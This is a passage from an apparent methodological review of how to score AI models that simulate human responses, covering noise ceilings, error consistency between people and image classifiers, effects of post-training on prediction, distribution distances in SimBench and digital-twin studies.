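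Averaging the ratios can also distort the result. In the rerun, simulations given both interviews and survey answers reached a correlation of 0.86 with people's Big Five personality scores, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. The normalised correlation was still 1.00, probably because the ratio is calculated for each person and then averaged, so a few people with very low retest correlations can raise the average a lot. A standard correction for unreliability, which divides by the square root of the retest correlation, gave 0.88.

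A retest also can't show whether a simpler prediction would do as well. In five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, the 2024 simulations had a normalised correlation of 0.66. In the rerun, Park and colleagues measured the errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and predicting the sample's mean choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The participants' own retest was off by only 0.21, so individuals differed in consistent ways that the simulations had not captured.

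The time between the two tests also matters. If it is too short, people may remember their answers, which raises the standard, and if it is too long, their opinions may change. On 108 of the 131 questions that allowed a comparison, participants were more consistent over two weeks than respondents in the General Social Survey's own panels were over longer periods, so the two-week standard was not especially easy to meet.

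### Estimating the ceiling with a flexible model

Another way to find out how predictable people are is to build the best predictor one can from the data, without caring whether it explains anything. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table. If many people have valued the same lottery, the table predicts the average of their valuations for the next person. They then define the completeness of a theory as

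(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − error of the table)

The naive rule might be to guess at random. If its error is 100, the theory's is 70 and the table's is 60, the theory has made 30 of the 40 points of improvement available, so it is 75% complete. The data are divided into ten parts so that the table is not tested on the same answers used to build it. The table and the theory are fitted on nine parts and their errors measured on the tenth, and this is repeated for each part.

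They applied the measure to Cumulative Prospect Theory, an account of choice under risk in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give uneven weight to probabilities. The theory predicted how much people thought lotteries were worth with a mean squared error of 67.38, which is hard to interpret alone, and a completeness of 95%. The best theory of how people try to produce random sequences, such as coin flips, was only 24% complete.

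For random sequences, a better theory could improve the predictions a lot with the information already available, but for lotteries there is little left to gain unless researchers add new information, such as who is choosing. The table is the best possible predictor only among models that use the same information, so a language model that also had a person's earlier choices could beat it.

High completeness is less impressive in a model that could have fitted any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial datasets. The paper pairs the two measures because a theory that fits human choices well but arbitrary choices badly has captured something about people.

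A lookup table needs many responses to each item. When there are too few, researchers can train a neural network, which also learns from responses to similar items. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained one on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should kill. They also fitted a simple choice model, which adds up a value for each character on a side and subtracts penalties if saving that side requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally.

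Their method, scientific regret minimisation, improves the simple model by comparing it with the network instead of with the data. The reason is that the largest gaps between a model and the data are often noise. If f is the true share of people who choose an option, g the simple model's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise, then

average squared gap between data and model = average of (f − g)² + σ²

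The gap between the network and the simple model includes the network's errors but not σ², so it is the better guide once there is enough data to make those errors smaller than the noise.

The largest gap between prediction and data came in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas the share was between 11.3% and 25.5%, so Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the simple model was not at fault. Chance could hardly produce such a result with 649 people, and a recording error seems more likely. Split-half reliability would have missed such an error, because both halves of the sample would have agreed.

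The gaps between the simple model and the network were more useful. Many occurred in dilemmas where a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one of these, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would hit the human, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The researchers corrected this error by adding a rule that humans come before animals, and they used other gaps to find further rules. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

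This doesn't prove that 76.8% is the ceiling, because a better network might score higher. A lookup table reached 80.4%, but Agrawal and colleagues tested it on the same decisions they had used to build it, which makes its score too high. The best accuracy achievable from the dilemma alone is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%. The simple model is at least 88% complete if the naive rule is a coin flip.

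*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) suggests using small language models trained on psychology experiments in the same way, though only for the kinds of experiment in their training data.

### Low ceilings and ceilings for one group

Dividing by the ceiling can make a weak model look strong. Suppose the two halves of a dataset correlate at only 0.10. The ceiling is then 0.43, and a model that correlates with the human averages at 0.35 reaches 82% of it. This is about the same share as in the sentence example, but this model explains only 12% of the variance in the averages, compared with 49% for the model in that example.

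The estimate is also unstable when reliability is low. If the halves had correlated at 0.15, the same model would have reached 69% of the ceiling, and at 0.05 it would have reached 113%. Maier and colleagues also found that the estimates are biased when the signal is weak and there are few items. Random error sometimes makes the estimated reliability negative, and since a negative number has no real square root, researchers replace it with zero. Estimates that are too high stay as they are, so the average is too high. With data like these, collecting more responses is more useful than correcting the score. At a minimum, a paper should report the raw score and the ceiling as well as the ratio.

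A ceiling also applies only to the items and people it was measured on. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same model's completeness changed with the experiments they used to measure it. Among the participants in the study by Park and colleagues, two-week consistency in the rerun differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent ideological groups, and by 3.7 points between the most and least consistent racial groups. A single ceiling for the whole sample is too high for some of these groups and too low for others. A model may be less accurate for one group partly because that group's members are harder to predict, even from their own earlier answers.

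Pooling two groups that disagree can completely hide a model's failure to predict either one. Suppose half the sample always gives the opposite yes-or-no answer to the other half, and which half says yes varies from question to question. Every question has a true average of 50% yes, so a random split of the whole sample finds almost no reliable differences between questions, and the ceiling on the correlation is close to zero. Within each group, people agree perfectly and the ceiling is 1. A model that predicts 50% for every question would look as good as the pooled data allow, yet it would be wrong about both groups. Researchers who expect such a divide need enough raters in each group to estimate its ceiling separately.

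## Accuracy, correlation and shared errors

A noise ceiling shows how high a score could go, but not whether the score measures the right thing. Two common scores, accuracy and correlation, can both be very high for a model whose answers to individual items are unlike people's. When the items have correct answers, researchers can also check whether the model and people get the same items wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

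Suppose a person and a model each name 75 of 100 photographs correctly. Each has an accuracy of 75%, whether they missed the same 25 photographs or had no misses in common.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared three sets of human labels with 13 image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. People were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers between 84.5% and 90%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another but different mistakes from people. People were more accurate than a classifier on the photographs where it was least confident.

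The classifiers learned from human labels, including wrong ones, but Liu and colleagues chose training methods designed to cope with wrong labels, which probably made the classifiers less likely to repeat people's mistakes. Photographs that people labelled slowly or disagreed about were also hard for the classifiers.

### What correlation misses

Ratings usually have no correct answer, so researchers often correlate the model's ratings with people's average ratings. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It equals 1 whenever the points fall exactly on an upward-sloping line, even if the model's ratings are far from people's.

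Suppose people's average ratings of five actions are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Model A gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which is a constant shift of one point. Model B gives 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, so its slope is wrong and its ratings are too close together. Both models have a correlation of 1 with people. The average squared gap between the ratings does register these faults, because it has three parts:

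average squared gap = (m − h)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2 × s_m × s_h × (1 − r)

Here m and h are the mean ratings of the model and of people, and s_m and s_h are the standard deviations. Only the last part depends on the correlation. Model A's gap of 1 comes entirely from the first part, and Model B's gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the second.

AI ratings of moral scenarios can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. A later study, led by Matthew Grizzard, compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations and also found high correlations. But Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings differed clearly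 from people's in 52 of the 60. ChatGPT tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did and good ones as better, so the slope was too steep. It also rated neutral actions too favourably, an upward shift.

A wide range of items also raises the correlation. Suppose half the actions are mild and half are severe, and both people and the model rate the severe ones four points worse on average. Within each half, the model's ratings are unrelated to people's, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The overall correlation is still 0.80, although the model can only tell mild from severe. The 464 scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, so some of the 0.95 probably came from equally easy distinctions.

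Averaging items into categories can raise the correlation much further. Suppose a model correctly predicts how categories differ on average, but its predictions for items within a category are unrelated to the human judgements. Suppose also that, in both the predictions and the judgements, the variance within categories is four times the variance between them. The correlation across single items is then 0.20. If the researcher averages 25 items in each category and correlates the averages, it rises to 0.86, although the model predicts single items no better than before. Unlike averaging over raters, which removes noise that no model could predict, averaging over items removes differences that a good model should have predicted.

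Correlation is still useful. A researcher who wants to pick the most promising of ten messages only needs the right order, and if the model's ratings are all off by the same amount, a small human sample is enough to estimate that amount and subtract it. But if the model's ratings are going to replace people's, a paper should also report the average gap between the two, and should calculate both the correlation and the gap on single items.

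### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency measures how far two decision makers agree on which items they get right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each answer was correct. If the two have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

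chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two decision makers were right and wrong on exactly the same items. A κ of 0 means they agreed as often as independent decision makers would by chance, and a negative κ means they agreed less often than that.

If a person names 75% of a set of silhouettes correctly and a model names 54%, chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 0.52. If they are both right or both wrong on 60% of the silhouettes, κ is 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. The raw figure of 60% is much less impressive than it sounds, because their accuracies alone would produce 52% agreement by chance.

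In this example κ could not have exceeded about 0.56, because the person's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than the model's. The person was right and the model wrong on at least 21% of the silhouettes, so observed agreement could be at most 0.79 and κ at most 0.27/0.48.

When accuracies are far apart, the cap can be so low that κ is almost uninformative. People solved 38% of the trick puzzles used by Hagendorff and colleagues, and ChatGPT-4 solved 96%, so κ between ChatGPT-4 and a person of average accuracy could be at most 0.05. If either of the two being compared is always right, κ is 0 regardless of the other's answers.

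Error consistency also ignores whether two wrong answers match. On the bat puzzle, a person who answers 30 and a model that answers 45 count as agreeing, because both are wrong. Some researchers therefore add a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the items both got wrong. Items with no correct answer, such as opinion questions, need a different approach, for example applying Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves.

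### The first results for image classifiers

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. Ordinary photographs were too easy, since people and networks both got about 96% right, so most of the comparison used altered images: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For the combined images, the shape counted as the correct answer. Ten people had classified the altered images in an earlier experiment, where they saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog.

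On the mixed images, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks were much more like one another, with a κ of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to brains and behaviour, but its error consistency with people was no higher than ResNet-50's and slightly lower than that of AlexNet, a 2012 network.

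Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. However, some of the κ values had to be low because accuracy limits how high κ can be. The table shows the average accuracies of people and ResNet-50 in their data, and the highest κ that each pair of accuracies allows.

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
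| Mixed shape and texture | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With mixed images, a κ of 0.07 is more than half of what was possible, although it is far below the human figure of 0.33. This doesn't make ResNet-50 a good model of human vision. Accuracy alone shows that the network is clearly doing something different, since it recognises 14% of line drawings and people recognise 87%.

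The silhouettes are a fairer test because the accuracies are closer. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs also made mistakes more like those of humans on the silhouettes, although their accuracy on photographs explained only a quarter of the variation in κ. There was no such trend on mixed images or line drawings.

A network trained on images with altered textures classified images by shape 81% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary network, and its κ with people on mixed images was 0.195. Relying on shape also made the network more accurate, which raised the highest κ it could reach and probably explains part of the gain.

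### Later vision models

Researchers have since tested many more models on Model-vs-Human, a benchmark from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) with 17 sets of altered images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the average scores below. ViT-22B is a very large image classifier, OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions, and Imagen is an image generator adapted to classify images.

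| Decision maker | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Another person | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Imagen's score and its strong preference for shape over texture had suggested that learning to generate images makes a model see more like people do. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that preference as 99%, compared with 96% for people. Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Shrinking OpenCLIP's images in the same way raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.35, and blurring them raised it to 0.37.

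The blur probably works because people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much of the fine detail that unblurred images gave the models. Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength by trying several on the benchmark itself, which could have inflated the result. But a filter taken directly from older measurements of human vision did about as well, at 0.365.

The blur also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's. Among the OpenCLIP models, error consistency tended to be highest when accuracy matched the human level. A model that keeps improving past that point must eventually lose error consistency, because it stops making the mistakes people make. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* also reports that accuracy difference, raw agreement and error consistency each rank the models differently, so which model looks most human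 can depend on which measure a paper reports.

Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best possible set of answers would reach 0.67, at an accuracy of 0.67, compared with the human figure of 0.43. A model can beat another person here, as it can beat a retest, because its predictions don't have to contain one individual's random slips. The upper bound is generous, though, because it comes from the same human responses used for scoring.

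Average scores also hide large differences between easy and hard images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the benchmark's distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. With mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, a newer design, although the transformers were often more accurate. With severe distortions, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency fell close to zero under blur and one kind of noise. Models trained on both images and text did well in both groups. The researchers left out distortions so strong that people were only guessing, because guesses provide no systematic human behaviour to match.

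Xu and colleagues also measured misclassification agreement, which didn't always vary with error consistency. When they severely reduced the contrast, people and models largely agreed on which images were recognisable but gave different wrong answers to the rest. Overall, no model they tested came close to the level of agreement between people.

On the newer distortions in *LAION-C* (2025), models' error consistency with people was between 0.15 and 0.45. Each image had only one human response, so there is no figure for agreement between people, which makes it hard to judge whether 0.45 is high.

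### How many trials error consistency needs

Most of these papers compare models whose scores differ by a few hundredths. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the data can support such comparisons.

They first gave κ a more concrete interpretation. Suppose a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. The κ of 0.33 between two people is therefore what we would see if one had copied a third of the other's results, though it doesn't imply that any copying took place.

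If the accuracies differ, κ equals the share copied multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. For the silhouettes, with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.54, the factor is 0.78, so a κ of 0.17 corresponds to copying 21% of the person's results. If people get half the items right, the factor is 1 and κ has the same meaning for every model. Klein and colleagues, however, advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%, partly because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard.

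They used the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in κ. For an experiment with 400 images, they drew 400 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 trials, the interval was about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the whole gap between people and machines on Model-vs-Human. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about 0.13 with 1,000 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each decision maker, while the 2020 experiments with line drawings and silhouettes had 160 each.

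Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the results for 52 models on Model-vs-Human. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people. But every model's interval overlapped with that of the model ranked next to it, so the benchmark can't distinguish between adjacent models. The broad order was more stable, and a typical resampled ranking kept about 94% of model pairs in their original order.

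The results for Brain-Score were less certain. Its best model, CLIP, stood out, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them to estimate the uncertainty intervals.

Two models can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. All the models classified the same images, so an unusually hard set would lower many of their scores together. Bootstrapping the difference between two models' scores would cancel some of that shared noise and might detect differences that separate intervals miss. A paper that claims one model is more humanlike than another should report that test.

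### Psych-201 and the cost of training for correct answers

Vision models can become so accurate that they no longer make the mistakes humans make. Something similar seems to happen to language models when developers train them to give good answers. In the largest test so far, Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, which has about 26 million responses, and found that post-trained models predicted these responses slightly less well than their base models did. The gap was 0.07 standard deviations for models with added training on images, half the gap for reasoning models.

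To calculate the gaps, the researchers took the difference between the two models' negative log-likelihoods in each experiment, expressed it in standard deviations, and averaged across experiments. An experiment with 50 participants therefore counts as much as one with thousands. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, across three model families and many sizes.

Most of the growth in the gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base models came in one step, from 0.04 in version 2.5 to 0.13 in the third generation. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people. A widening gap therefore means that new chatbots are falling further behind their own base models, not necessarily that they predict people worse than old chatbots did.

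Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models were also less accurate on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-training had changed which response the models ranked as most likely.

Certainty could still be one of several causes. To measure its contribution, researchers could soften each model's probabilities by a single factor, fitted on separate data, and see how much of the gap is left.

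The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Chatbots normally receive input in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. The main comparison left the template out, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse with it. Adding details about the participant, such as age and nationality, made almost no difference to any model.

The gap was largest for reasoning and psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at language tasks because they are models of human language. They also suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the mental shortcuts people use.

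### Games where the result reverses

As described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people better in multi-round games but worse in lotteries and in all 12 types of one-shot game tested.

The researchers tested their explanation, that post-training pulls predictions towards normative solutions, using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. People stay fairly close to the equilibrium in one-shot games, where the share who chose each option had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium prediction. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models.

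The measure changed along with the games, which complicates comparisons between them. In the multi-round games, every decision had its own history, so Shapira and colleagues correlated the model's probability with single decisions, coded 1 or 0. In the one-shot games and lotteries, many people faced the same problem, so the researchers used the share of people who chose each option. Averaging over people removes noise and raises the correlations, and it might also affect which model has the higher correlation.

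Comparing the first round of the multi-round games with later rounds helps to separate the two explanations, because the measure stayed the same. In round one, when the players had no history, the post-trained model won 61 to 32 in bargaining. It also led 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although margins that small could easily be chance. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. So the history of the game seems to matter, whatever the measure.

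The prompt format made little difference here as well. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or both received the chat template.

### Earlier studies that found the opposite

Two papers from 2024 reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3 on subject-verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with human feedback resembled people most, even in its errors, and was more uncertain where people differed more. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) put 40 models through seven psychology experiments and found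 that human feedback and larger size both brought behaviour closer to people's. Three of *CogBench*'s four authors later worked on Psych-201.

The conflict over language is especially sharp, because Contreras Kallens and colleagues found a gain in psycholinguistics, one of the two areas where Psych-201 shows the greatest loss.

The models' initial accuracy may be part of the explanation. The original GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, and a model that doesn't understand it is supposed to judge a sentence won't judge it as people do. On tasks that people mostly get right, training that helps a model do the task at all should also make its judgements more like theirs. Once the model is as accurate as people, further training can only make its judgements less like theirs. This would fit the pattern in vision, where error consistency was highest at human accuracy, and the growing gap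 across Qwen generations. It is less convincing for choices between lotteries, which often have no correct answer.

The studies also gave the models different tasks. *CogBench* had each model do the experiments itself and compared summary measures of its behaviour with people's. In Psych-201, the model is given the record of a person's session so far, including earlier mistakes, and has to predict the next response. Base models are trained to continue a text in the same way it has been going, which could give them an advantage when the record is long. A post-trained model may be more likely to give a good answer regardless of what the person did before.

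This could also explain much of the disagreement between Binz and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues. The two papers partly concern the same human choices, because Psych-201 includes data from the study that supplied Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games. But Shapira and colleagues presented each game alone, while a Psych-201 transcript also contains the person's choices in earlier games. The results may not conflict on those games. Binz and colleagues report an average across economic games, so post-trained models could do better on the one-shot games and still do worse on average.

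Researchers could test this directly by giving base and post-trained models the same one-shot games, with and without the person's earlier choices, and scoring the predictions with both correlation and negative log-likelihood. If the base models predicted better only when given the earlier choices, the history would explain the conflict between the papers. If the better model instead depended on which measure was used, the conflict would mostly be due to the papers' different measures of a good prediction.

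## Matching the spread of answers and the individual

Suppose 60% of people choose option A on a question and 40% choose B. A model without information about the individual respondents is most accurate if it always answers A, which matches 60% of them. But if a researcher ran that model as 100 simulated participants, all 100 would choose A, and the disagreement among people would not show up in the results. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 would produce about 60 As and 40 Bs, as people do. Each of its sampled answers would match a randomly chosen person's only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4), so a test of accuracy would rank it below the model that always answers A.

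A model has to predict how much people disagree, as well as their most common answer. Answer A is the most common whether 60% or 95% of people choose it, but a pollster would report those two results very differently.

### Distances between distributions

Let p_k be the share of people who choose option k, and q_k the share the model gives it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

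TV = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.40 for the model that always answers A, because 40 of its 100 simulated participants would have to switch to B, and zero for the model that answers A with a probability of 0.6.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

and equals the model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) minus the lowest NLL possible on that question, here 0.67 nats. The table adds a model that gives A a probability of 0.9.

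| Model's probability for A | Accuracy of its likelier answer | Total variation | KL divergence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.40 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

KL is infinite in the top row because the model gave no probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. KL also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the model's and people's shares in the formula changes the top row's value to 0.51.

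Neither measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, counts how many steps the answers would have to move on average, which is one step for the first model and four for the second. The formula is

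W = Σ |P_k − Q_k|

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of people's and the model's answers at or below point k.

Total variation suits choices with no natural order, such as which animal is in a photograph. Wasserstein distance suits rating scales, although it treats every step on the scale as equally large. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the revised version of Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans, uses the two measures this way. They avoided KL partly because there is often an answer that some real participants gave but no simulated participant gives.

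Sampling error inflates all of these distances. On the 60–40 question, even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would differ from the measured shares by about 0.08 on average with 25 respondents, and by about 0.04 with 100.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets into one test of how well language models predict distributions of answers. The datasets include national surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. For base models, they read the probability of each option. They asked post-trained models to state the percentages. The score for an item is

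100 × (1 − TV of the model / average TV of an even spread)

where an even spread gives every option the same probability and the average covers all items in the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model no better than an even spread scores about 0. Suppose an even spread is off by 0.25 on average. The model that always answers A would then score −60 on the 60–40 question, but 80 on a question where 95% of people choose A.

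The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, meaning its error was about two-fifths lower than that of predicting an even spread of answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering did not raise its score (39.46).

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Scores rose with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But general ability is not enough, since Centaur came second on distributions in *BehaviorBench* despite being built on an older Llama model and competing with much newer ones.

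The average hides large differences between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on a set of American opinion questions but only 6 on choices between lotteries, −9 on a questionnaire about manipulativeness, −19 on jokes and −38 on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models less likely to imitate unusual or disreputable views, which could explain the manipulativeness score. The scoring may also contribute. When people are almost evenly split on most items in a dataset, predicting an even split is nearly right, and a small error is enough to bring a model's score below 0.

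Models also did worse when predicting the answers of a particular group instead of the whole population. Their scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

They sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, scaled so that 1 is a perfectly even split, and compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss above it. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the 60–40 question is well within the range where instruction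 tuning lowers the score.

Hu and colleagues explain this with the two directions of KL. A base model learns to minimise the direction in the formula above, which heavily penalises it for giving almost no probability to any answer that people give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback minimises the reverse direction, measured against a distribution that favours highly rated answers. That direction penalises a model only slightly for concentrating on one good answer and leaving out the others, as the 0.51 above illustrates. Hu and colleagues also estimated that instruction tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better understanding of the task, and took away 1.7 by narrowing the model's answers.

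In SimBench, the larger instruction-tuned models beat their base versions overall, whereas Binz and colleagues found that post-training usually made predictions worse. The difference in method matters because only the post-trained models in SimBench could state their percentages directly.

### Answers that vary too little

A post-trained model can more easily state that 40% of people would choose B than choose B in 40% of its own answers. Park and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 questions from the General Social Survey 200 times each, with no information about the respondent. The model gave the same answer all 200 times on 83% of the questions.

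Researchers often try to restore the variety by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. This can reproduce the overall distribution of answers without reproducing how individuals answer. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, or that every person is unsure and chooses A 60% of the time. The total variation distance between the two cases is zero, but asking each person twice would reveal the difference. Everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, while only 52% would in the second.

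Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this distinction to measure conceptual diversity, meaning how much people's ideas of the same thing differ. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later picked again. Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between one person's two colours for a word with the distance between different people's colours. If everyone drew on the same vague association, the two distances would be about equal. The measure is the average difference between these distances, divided by √2. For people it was 15.82, so two people's colours were on average about 22 units further apart than one person's two choices.

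They also used people's judgements of which animals or politicians are most alike. A statistical model used these judgements to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. The estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues ran the same tasks on five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had extra training towards answers that people or another AI preferred. To create simulated populations, they raised the temperature or began the prompt with a person's race, gender, home town, age and job. They also tried irrelevant and scrambled text, to test whether any variation in the prompt would increase diversity. None of these methods made any model as diverse as the human participants, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts. The models are small and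 old, and they had to type colour codes while people clicked on colours, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models.

Persona prompts, which describe the person the model should answer as, can create another kind of misleading variety. Suppose a sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 70% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans say yes to a question. A model that makes every Democrat say yes and every Republican say no gets the overall 50–50 split right. But within each party, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human answers is 0.30, because the model exaggerates the difference between the parties and removes the disagreement inside them.

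Simulated samples show the same pattern in practice. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. According to the centre's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Researchers should therefore calculate distances within groups as well as for the whole sample.

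### Matching a particular person

A model that matches the distribution of answers in every group may still fail to predict which members of a group say yes. Digital twins, which are models prompted with one person's earlier answers, are intended to solve this problem.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on bias. Twins, which are AI models prompted with one person's answers, were 72% accurate on questions left out of the prompt. Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with models given only a person's demographics.

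Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record and answered the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes in total. Science Advances published the paper in 2026, and Gupta (2026) covered it for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

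Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale therefore scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
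|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

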